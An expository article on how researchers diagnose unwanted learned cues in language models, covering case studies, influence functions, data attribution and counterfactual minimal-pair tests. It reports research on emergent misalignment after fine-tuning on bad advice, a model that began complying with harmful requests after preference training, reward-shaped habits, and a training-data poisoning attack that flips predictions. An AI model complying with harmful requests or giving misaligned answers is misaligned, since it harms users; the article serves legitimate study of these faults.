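# Diagnosing an unwanted learned cue before choosing how to retrain a model

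## What a learned cue is, and what it means to diagnose one

Machine-learning models pick up regularities from their training data, including some that their developers neither planned nor noticed. A model can then respond to a turn of phrase, a formatting habit or a stray number when it should respond to the content. For example, in *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a chat model from the AI company Anthropic, "Is 5+8=13?" It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Something about the question had set off a rebuttal even though the model had the sum right.

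To find out what triggers the wrong answer, Murray and colleagues asked the model about a similar sum in about sixty wordings, 20 times each. The model always answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Writing the 5 as 5.0 cut the error rate to 5%, but writing the 2 as 2.0 left it at 100%. So the answer depends on details that have no bearing on the arithmetic. The researchers found no clear rule of syntax or formatting that explains the pattern, so the trigger is only partly identified.

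A cue is a feature of the input that a model's behaviour depends on. Most cues are harmless or necessary. For example, a model should write Python code when a user requests it. An unwanted learned cue is one that the model learned in training but that its developers did not intend it to use. Researchers also call it a shortcut or a spurious cue.

A cue is a feature that a particular model relies on, and it is easy to confuse with an artifact, which is defined by the dataset. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls a feature an artifact if its presence correlates with the label in the training data but would not do so in an ideal sample of the task. A given model may or may not use it. For example, film reviews on IMDB sometimes contain a score such as "8/10", which reveals whether the review is positive. Pezeshkpour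 and colleagues replaced the score in 100 such reviews with 10 minus the score. Their classifier changed its prediction on 34 of them, so the score was a cue for that classifier, though clearly not the only one.

### How training teaches an unintended correlation

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, each of which can teach the model an unwanted cue.

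In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example responses and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more likely. Everything in an example affects the adjustment, whether or not it is relevant to the task. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) write the adjustment from example i as $g_i = g_i^T + g_i^S$, where the T part teaches the task and the S part teaches whatever else accompanies it in the curated data. Training applies only the sum. If what accompanies the task stays the same across examples while the task varies, the S parts all push in one direction and add up. The split is a modelling assumption, but real datasets show the pattern. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which has published all its training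 data. They found that the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in those data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The finished model sometimes writes code in reply to elaborately worded prompts that do not ask for any.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one, but the pair doesn't record why that response was accepted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a resulting problem in OLMo 2 7B, another open Ai2 model. The model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, until DPO, after which it complied with many of them. Without the formatting instruction, it refused both before and after DPO. The training pairs that best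 matched this change often had a harmful prompt with detailed instructions on tone and format, an accepted response that complied, and a rejected one that refused. Goodfire's researchers suspect that such pairs were systematically mislabelled.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The unintended correlation can be in the scoring. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score responses with creature words higher than other responses to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly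 the same relative proportion. Developers also reuse model outputs as SFT examples, so a rewarded habit can end up in later training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data of a later model, GPT-5.5.

Later training stages do not reliably undo what earlier ones taught. Murray and colleagues measured three unintended habits in Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. The habits grew in some cases and shrank in others, with no pattern the researchers could predict, but in general they did not disappear. So it can make sense to search the SFT data for the cause of a fault in a finished model.

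### The trigger and its origin

A diagnosis is a tested claim about which cue drives a failure, which part of the training signal taught the model to use that cue, or both. Researchers can test a claim about the cue by changing the input while keeping the model fixed. To test where the cue came from, they have to change the training data or the reward and train the model again, which takes far more compute.

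Researchers can learn about a trigger without knowing its origin. In the Haiku case, Murray and colleagues had only prompts and answers to work with. SURF, the search tool that found the failure, needs nothing else. Their rewordings narrow down what sets off the rebuttal but don't show which training examples taught it.

Conversely, training data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to a given behaviour, can show which examples matter most without identifying a feature of the prompt that triggers the behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used it to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. Retraining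 without the highest-scoring fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%. Leaving out a random fifth barely changed it, and leaving out the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. These shifts are modest, but they show that some examples matter more than others.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same artifacts, and each missed something the other caught. For the film reviews, a method that highlights influential words in the input ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words in 78% of cases. A method that retrieves influential training examples never did so when used alone. Retrieval did better on a cue in a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers there tend to answer yes when the second sentence reuses the words of the first. Highlighting words helps little when every word in the second sentence overlaps,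 but the retrieved training examples made the pattern visible. Combining the two approaches worked better than using either alone, and the best combination surfaced the film ratings in 99% of cases.

Sometimes researchers can identify both the trigger and its origin. About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts ask things like when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example responses correctly deny that he did. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The trigger is the form of the question, and the suspected origin is the 250 denials. Murray and colleagues tested this by training models with fewer of the denials, or with added examples that accept true attributions, and both changes reduced the false denials. Without such a retraining run, the link between "elucidate" and code remains a strong lead, based on how often the two occur together.

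Answering one question can also make the other easier to answer. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which led the investigators to examine the reward.

### How to tell whether a diagnosis helps

A diagnosis can be correct and still add nothing to the repair. Perhaps more ordinary training data would have cured the fault, or perhaps it would have been enough to correct the mistakes as users reported them. Targeted data are training data that developers choose or write in response to a diagnosis; generic data are additional training data chosen without using it. An experiment that could show the value of a diagnosis would compare four arms. For the lightning-rod fault they might look like this:

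- Leave the model and its training data unchanged.
- Add a few hundred ordinary questions and answers, or delete 250 training examples at random. Any benefit here comes from further training, or from having less data, and owes nothing to the diagnosis.
- Train on the observed failures, which means taking the questions that the model got wrong and supplying the right answers. Someone has to notice the failures for this, but nobody has to understand them.
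- Delete the 250 traced denials, or write true attributions in the same question form for many other inventors.

The last two arms can end up similar. If testers have collected failures of every sort, the corrections cover much the same cases as data written from a diagnosis. The diagnosis should matter most when the known failures are few or unrepresentative.

The arms also need equal budgets. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each method a budget of 1,000 synthetic examples, with the same teacher model writing the responses and the same training settings. Its random arm drew on the same professional domain, finance or law, as the targeted arm, so more exposure to the domain could not explain a difference between them. Deleting data also reduces the number of training steps. Paulo and colleagues made up the missing steps by repeating some of the remaining examples and saw almost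 no change in their results. Equal example counts still leave out the cost of making the diagnosis, which a developer with a fixed budget would want to include.

Researchers must then test all the arms on fresh inputs. A model trained on corrected sums might accept "Is 2+5=7?" but still deny the same sum in another wording. It might also start agreeing that 2+5=8, so researchers need to measure side effects separately. Murray and colleagues did this in the invention experiments and found that the models still rejected false attributions more than 90% of the time in every condition. *ProbeLLM* (2026) trained models on failures found by an automated search and tested them on both a general evaluation set and an error-prone one. Scores on the general set held steady. Scores on the error-prone set rose until the training set reached 150 to 200 examples and then fell slightly, possibly because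 redundant failures pulled the models towards narrow patterns.

Most studies omit at least one of the four arms, often the one that trains on observed failures. Paulo and colleagues and Goodfire both compared an unmodified dataset, random removal and diagnosis-led removal. *LegendBench* (2026), which tests how well models read chart legends, compared an untouched model with random and diagnosis-guided fine-tuning at the same budget. Gupta and colleagues also had no arm that trained on observed failures. Murray and colleagues varied the traced examples and the counterexamples to them, but had no random-removal arm. Beating random data shows that the diagnosis carries information, but not whether correcting the known mistakes would have worked as well.

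*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full comparison, in school and competition mathematics. A stronger model read a small model's attempts at problems that were difficult for the small model and listed the missing skills. The researchers then gave extra weight to training questions that need those skills. A comparison arm gave extra weight to training questions whose text resembled the difficult problems, which is close to training on the failures themselves. Each fine-tuned arm in the table used about 9,500 examples, and scores are the percentage of held-out MATH benchmark problems answered correctly.

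| Arm | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| Generic: the training set with rewritten solutions | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| Questions similar to the difficult ones | 46.0 | 57.5 |
| Questions chosen by missing skill | 51.5 | 58.4 |

The diagnosis-led arm scored highest on both models, beating the similar-questions arm by 5.5 points on Llama but only 0.9 on Qwen. It also led by 3.7 and 2.5 points on the average across nine mathematics benchmarks, so the gain extended beyond the benchmark used for the diagnosis. However, the models in these experiments lacked a skill, such as algebra, and needed practice, whereas Haiku could already add 5 and 8.

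## How influence functions trace a behaviour to training examples

The surest way to find out whether a training example matters is to delete it, train the model again and compare the two models. Paulo and colleagues had 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, so checking each one like this would have taken 5,900 training runs. An influence function estimates each example's effect from a single trained model, using a formula for how much a behaviour would change if that example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for small models, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

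### Deriving the estimate

Call the training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and the model's adjustable weights, or parameters, $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

If one example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters become $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$, which minimise $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. Since $z$ already contributes $L(z,\theta)/n$ to the average, setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels that contribution, which is equivalent to deleting the example.

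The next step is to find how far the parameters move. At a minimum the gradient, written $\nabla$, is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ is close to $\hat\theta$. Call the difference $\Delta$. The gradient of $R$ was zero at $\hat\theta$, and moving by $\Delta$ changes it by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. This gives $H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, and therefore

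$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ gives the direction and strength of $z$'s pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ accounts for what Koh and Liang call the resistance of the other training points. The parameters barely move in directions that would quickly raise the loss on those points, but they move a long way in directions that would hardly change it.

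Finally, let $\phi(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour of interest. A small move $\Delta$ changes it by about $\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ gives the estimated effect of deleting $z$:

$$\phi(\hat\theta_{-z}) - \phi(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without $z$. Here a positive value means that deleting $z$ would increase the behaviour. Papers differ on the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

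Researchers often choose $\phi$ to be the loss on one test example, but it can be any quantity with a gradient. To measure misalignment, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model score them. They then weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore get weights of opposite sign, and whatever they share, such as being advice in English, largely cancels out.

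Koh and Liang tested the method on a fault they had planted. They trained a simple model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 children who had not returned. Only four children were left, three of whom had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. They picked one of these errors and scored how much each training patient had influenced it. The four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. A related calculation, which estimates the effect of editing an example's features, did point to the child feature.

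### A worked example, and why groups are harder

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6, and the model has a single parameter $\theta$, which it predicts every time. With the squared loss $L(z,\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$, the best value of $\theta$ is the mean, 3. The gradient for a 6 is $\theta - z = -3$. Every example has a second derivative of 1, so $H = 1$. Let the behaviour be the prediction itself, $\phi(\theta) = \theta$, whose gradient is 1. The estimated effect of deleting one 6 is then

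$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-3) = -0.6.$$

Deleting one 6 leaves 1, 1, 1 and 6, which have a mean of 2.25. The true change is therefore −0.75, so the estimate of −0.6 is 20% too small. Deleting both 6s lowers the mean to 1, a change of −2, but the two estimates sum to −1.2, which is 40% too small.

The error arises because the Hessian still includes all five examples, although only four remain after one deletion and three after two. For $k$ deleted 6s, the estimated change in the mean is $-3k/5$ and the true change is $-3k/(5-k)$, so the gap widens as more are deleted. If the 6s are deleted one at a time, the first deletion lowers the mean by 0.75 and the second lowers it by 1.25. The first deletion has a smaller effect because the remaining 6 still raises the mean.

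This matters for unwanted cues because models usually learn them from many similar examples. Deleting any one of the 250 denials in Tülu 3's data might change little, since the model would still learn the habit from the other 249. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) describe the risk that every example in a cluster has a low score even though removing the whole cluster would change the model a lot. They also study a correction that recomputes the Hessian without the deleted examples. It is exact for squared loss, so it would give −2 here, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group.

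Influence estimates can also rank groups in the wrong order. Deleting the three 1s has an estimated effect of +1.2, the same size as the estimate for deleting the two 6s, but the true change is +3. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the estimate even had the wrong sign. The estimates were much better on real data. The researchers trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small. Such estimates are good enough to choose which group to delete first, but not to predict whether deleting it will fix the fault. Logistic regression is also a favourable case, because its loss has a single minimum.

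### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it by solving for the product $H^{-1}\nabla\phi$ with an iterative method that only multiplies $H$ by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as a gradient. They solve for this product once per behaviour, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient.

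*Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that $H$ may have no usable inverse for a deep network, because deep networks have many equally good parameter settings and training usually stops before reaching any of them. Researchers therefore replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ includes the curvature of the loss function but not the curvature of the network itself. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds a constant to the diagonal so that an inverse exists. More damping makes differences in curvature between directions matter less.

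**EK-FAC**, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes this matrix small enough to invert. It handles each layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million. A correction step then re-estimates the curvature along each of the resulting directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this approach on models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. However, EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to its gradients.

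**Gradient similarity** drops the Hessian altogether. It scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the behaviour, or by the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths. This can mistake harmful examples for helpful ones. Koh and Liang trained a model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and asked which training images helped it recognise a particular 7. Many of the harmful images were 7s that looked very different from the test image, but without the Hessian, every 7 seemed to help and every 1 seemed to hurt. Dropping the Hessian does not always matter this much. When Paulo and colleagues filtered their bad advice with both EK-FAC and cosine similarity, EK-FAC did only slightly better, and cosine similarity was much faster.

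**TracIn** applies the same comparison throughout training. At each saved checkpoint $t$, with parameters $\theta_t$ and learning rate $\eta_t$, it computes the dot product and adds up the results:

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla\phi(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

This captures examples that mattered early in training and whose gradients have since shrunk. But it treats each step's effect as permanent, even though later training may undo or amplify it.

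All these methods compare very long gradient vectors, one for each training example. **Random projection** shortens them by multiplying each one by the same random matrix, which roughly preserves their dot products. Paulo and colleagues used a 256-dimensional projection for each part of the network and computed gradients only for the small set of adapter weights that their fine-tuning changed. Projection adds noise, so the order of two examples with nearly equal scores is unreliable.

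**LESS**, a method from 2024, combines several of these shortcuts to choose fine-tuning data. A developer supplies a few examples of a target task, and LESS searches a large pool for training examples whose gradients point the same way. It uses adapter weights, random projection and several checkpoints, and it replaces the raw training gradient with the update that the Adam optimiser would make. It compares only directions because short responses tend to have large gradients and would otherwise dominate. Like TracIn, LESS ignores curvature. Its scores are meant for ranking candidates and don't predict how much a behaviour would change.

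**Datamodels** rely on retraining instead. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record the behaviour of each, and fit a linear regression that predicts the behaviour from which examples were included. Each example's score is its coefficient in the regression. This method needs no assumptions about gradients or minima, but it takes too many training runs to be practical for large language models, and it still treats the combined effect of examples as the sum of their individual effects. **TRAK** is a substitute that needs less computation. It treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are the projected gradients, because the effect of deleting an example from a linear model has a simple formula. It also averages over several trained networks. Its accuracy depends on how closely the linear model matches the real network and on how many networks the researchers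 can train.

### The dispute over accuracy

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum, that training reached it, and that deleting an example barely moves the parameters. Deep networks can violate all three. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a network that had not finished converging, but the network had only about 2,600 parameters.

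*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether this success would extend to other networks. On a small network that classified flowers, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a 50-layer network, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images tried.

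However, the ImageNet figure partly reflects a poor benchmark. Basu and colleagues estimated the true effect of deleting an image by training the finished model for two more epochs without it. Even with no image deleted, two more epochs lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of deleting a single image out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, followed up this idea by splitting the mismatch into five parts. Three accounted for most of it. First, retraining usually starts from random weights, whereas the formula describes small changes to the trained weights. Second, damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Third, if training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. The other two parts, the linear approximation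 and the approximate inverse, are errors of calculation and were much smaller.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concluded that influence functions estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining. To compute the PBRF directly, researchers adjust the trained model to raise its loss on the chosen example, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving far from its current weights. The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three versions of the "true" effect, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

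| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

This supports the calculation more than the usual interpretation of it. The first column is the relevant one for a developer who plans to delete data and train from scratch, and the estimates there are useless. The PBRF is closer to making a finished model forget one example. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and the PBRF has become a standard way to justify the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as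 a version without the unrealistic assumptions.

Later criticism concerned language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether the top-scoring example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. When half the data were harmful, three gradient-based methods were right 82% to 95% of the time. When only 20 of 250 examples were harmful, the same methods were right at most 7% of the time on Llama 2 and 21% on Mistral. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the two texts, was right at least 96% of the time in every mixture.

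Li and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the Hessian tends to have low rank in models with very many parameters, so even light damping makes its inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix. Influence functions then do little more than measure gradient similarity, despite the extra computation. Second, fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence at which to compute the scores. Third, changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. The third argument is weak because influence functions account for the direction of the move as well as its length. Multiplying by $\nabla\phi$ can give two moves of equal length very different effects.

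The test also relies on the assumption that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the answer. Li and colleagues did some retraining to support this, and on two of three datasets, models trained on the examples chosen by activation similarity did better. But Paulo and colleagues found that the method that best recognises examples of a given kind is not always better at finding influential ones. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a harmfulness classifier recognised the bad examples almost perfectly and EK-FAC was less accurate, yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the retrained model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with the classifier. Activation similarity is a sensible first search when the harmful examples resemble the harmful answers. It seems less promising for a case such as emergent misalignment, where training on career advice affects answers about unrelated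 subjects. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so their results don't show how well the best curvature approximation would have done.

### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) is the most accurate recent method. Training is a chain of updates, and each update depends on the weights of the examples in its batch. *MAGIC* applies the chain rule backwards through every update to get the exact derivative of the behaviour with respect to each example's weight. It doesn't need a Hessian, and the model doesn't have to be trained to a minimum of the loss. To save memory, the method stores occasional checkpoints and reruns the training between them. It also fixes the random seed and the data order, so its predictions are about one particular training run.

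The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain after each removal, and compute the rank correlation between the actual and predicted behaviour. An LDS of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means chance. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' influence scores, so the measure assumes that effects add up.

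With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier, against about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, as the five-number example suggests. Tracing each behaviour takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one test example, that is less than TRAK or EK-FAC needs, but MAGIC's total grows with every further example, while theirs stays roughly constant. However, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such derivative gives predictions for every possible subset at once.

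These scores come from deleting random subsets, which is an easy case because each subset contains a mix of examples and removing it changes the model little. A developer who wants to remove a cue will delete similar examples that push the model in the same direction, and Koh and colleagues expected the largest errors for this kind of deletion.

Long training runs also make influence scores less reliable. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, compounding until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is close to chance. When the researchers attributed windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the LDS was 0.86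 to 0.99. The LDS of 0.97 on Gemma also came from fine-tuning an existing model. So the method seems to work well for cues learned in a short fine-tuning run but poorly for those learned in pretraining.

Even the accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the old and new scores for the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. This is a problem for repair because retraining rarely repeats the original run exactly. It may be less of a problem in fine-tuning, where Paulo and colleagues averaged over 12 combinations of seed and data order and could still tell high-scoring from low-scoring examples. Their scores partly carried over to other models but worked best on the model that produced them.

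Patterns across whole categories of data were more stable. In several runs, Lee and colleagues found that worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. When the researchers continued training without any worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Part of this effect may be due to format, because the test problems were laid out like the worked examples. The worked examples' scores averaged almost zero, so adding them up would not have shown that the category mattered.

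### Deleting an example is a different problem from finding a repair

Deletion scores, however accurate, cover only the examples already in the training set. The formula can also score a new example, using its gradient and $\varepsilon = +1/n$, but someone has to propose that example first. Koh and Liang estimate the effect of editing an example in much the same way, by adding the new version and subtracting the old one.

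For images, the derivative can help with the proposal because it shows which small changes to the pixels would have the most effect. Koh and Liang used it to attack a model by altering a single training image too slightly for anyone to see. Targeting one test image at a time, they could flip the retrained model's prediction on 335 of 591. Text doesn't allow such tiny changes, so for a language model developers have to write candidates or search for them, as LESS does in an existing pool. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC scores to guide the collection of new robot demonstrations. The scores estimate how changing the weight of each existing demonstration would affect performance on the target task. To use them to choose a new demonstration, developers also have to judge which demonstrations would count as similar to the existing ones.

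When a group is added rather than removed, influence functions tend to overstate the effect, as Koh and colleagues note. Suppose the two 6s among the five numbers are mistakes and the right answer is 1. Deleting them repairs the model completely. If they stay in, each additional 1 has an estimated effect of −0.4 on the mean, so five of them should bring it down from 3 to 1. They only bring it down to 2, because each added example reduces the effect of the next.

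The examples that caused a fault may be worth keeping. An accurate attribution method would presumably trace Tülu 3's false denial about Benjamin Franklin to the 250 denials that Murray and colleagues found, but those denials are correct. As an alternative repair, Murray and colleagues added true attributions, which a method that scores only existing training data could not have suggested. To write such examples, a developer has to know that the form of the question triggers the false denial. With only a list of influential examples, the developer would have to guess this from what the examples have in common.

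## How counterfactual tests show which input feature a model relies on

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a feature by changing only that feature in an input and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The two versions of the input form a minimal pair. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one version, citing excessive debts, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Neither answer mentioned religion.

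A single pair is weak evidence, because a model that samples its answers may decide the same application differently on another run. Over 2,500 applications, however, Sonnet approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. To rule out chance, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the decision changed. Suppose the model approves $b$ applications only with the feature and $c$ only without it. If the feature has no systematic effect, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and the test measures how far apart they are:

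$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

The reported p-value implies that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. Most of these changes cancelled out, so counting them all as effects of religion would exaggerate the bias nearly fourfold.

Other edits should change the model's answer, and it is a warning sign if they don't. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that judges whether a table supports a claim. If the table gives an album's release date as March 1979, the claim that it came out at the end of 1979 is false, and replacing "end" with "start" makes it true. Such edits to names, dates and numbers had little effect on the model's predictions, even when they reversed the correct answer. The model seemed to depend more on the claim's wording than on whether the claim matched the table.

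Minimal pairs also show which correlations in a dataset a model has picked up. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found ten surface patterns that predict the label in MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then edited each pattern out of many examples without changing the correct label. Although both models had trained on the same data, BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold.

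### Edits that change more than the cue

Editing one feature of a text without changing anything else is hard. Swapping a patient's gender, for instance, changes several words, and a model may react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the gender swap gives no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

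Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. They applied this baseline to an earlier study that reported medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold. The same method did find a small but clear gender bias on a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

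Sampling several answers to the unchanged prompt provides another useful comparison, because it shows how much the answers vary without an edit. Only an effect larger than this variation should be attributed to the edit. Recording the model's probabilities as well as its final answers also helps, because an edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 has affected the model even though the answer stays the same. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, probability-based measures detected effects far more reliably than the share of changed answers did.

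Researchers often have a language model write the edits, and it may also tidy the grammar or change the tone. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, deals with this by rewriting twice. To test the effect of sentiment, it turns a positive response into a negative one, then back into a positive one, and compares the two rewrites. The language model wrote both, so its unintended changes should largely cancel out.

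Cues that occur together are harder to separate. When an example contained several patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. For a set of online comments, they also removed one pattern at a time. BERT appeared to use all ten patterns in the joint test but only nine in this stricter one.

### Two tests on Tülu 3

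Murray and colleagues used counterfactual tests to find out whether two quirks of Tülu 3's training data had affected the finished model. One quirk is in a maths dataset that makes up 6.8% of the supervised fine-tuning data. There, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data, and 65% of responses use sympy, a Python package for symbolic maths. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it writes sympy code it has to make up the output.

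If the model had learned to associate LaTeX with sympy, adding LaTeX to a question should make it use sympy more often. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to questions from another maths dataset without changing their content. Sympy use rose by 50%, and accuracy fell because the outputs the model invented were often wrong. The model still had this habit after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems.

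The other quirk comes from training tasks in which the model extracts information from a passage. The prompts for these tasks have headings such as "Context:" and ask for brief answers such as "Yes" or "No". Murray and colleagues reformatted 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a collection of test tasks, in the same style but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and were often a single word with no working. Its accuracy fell by 14%.

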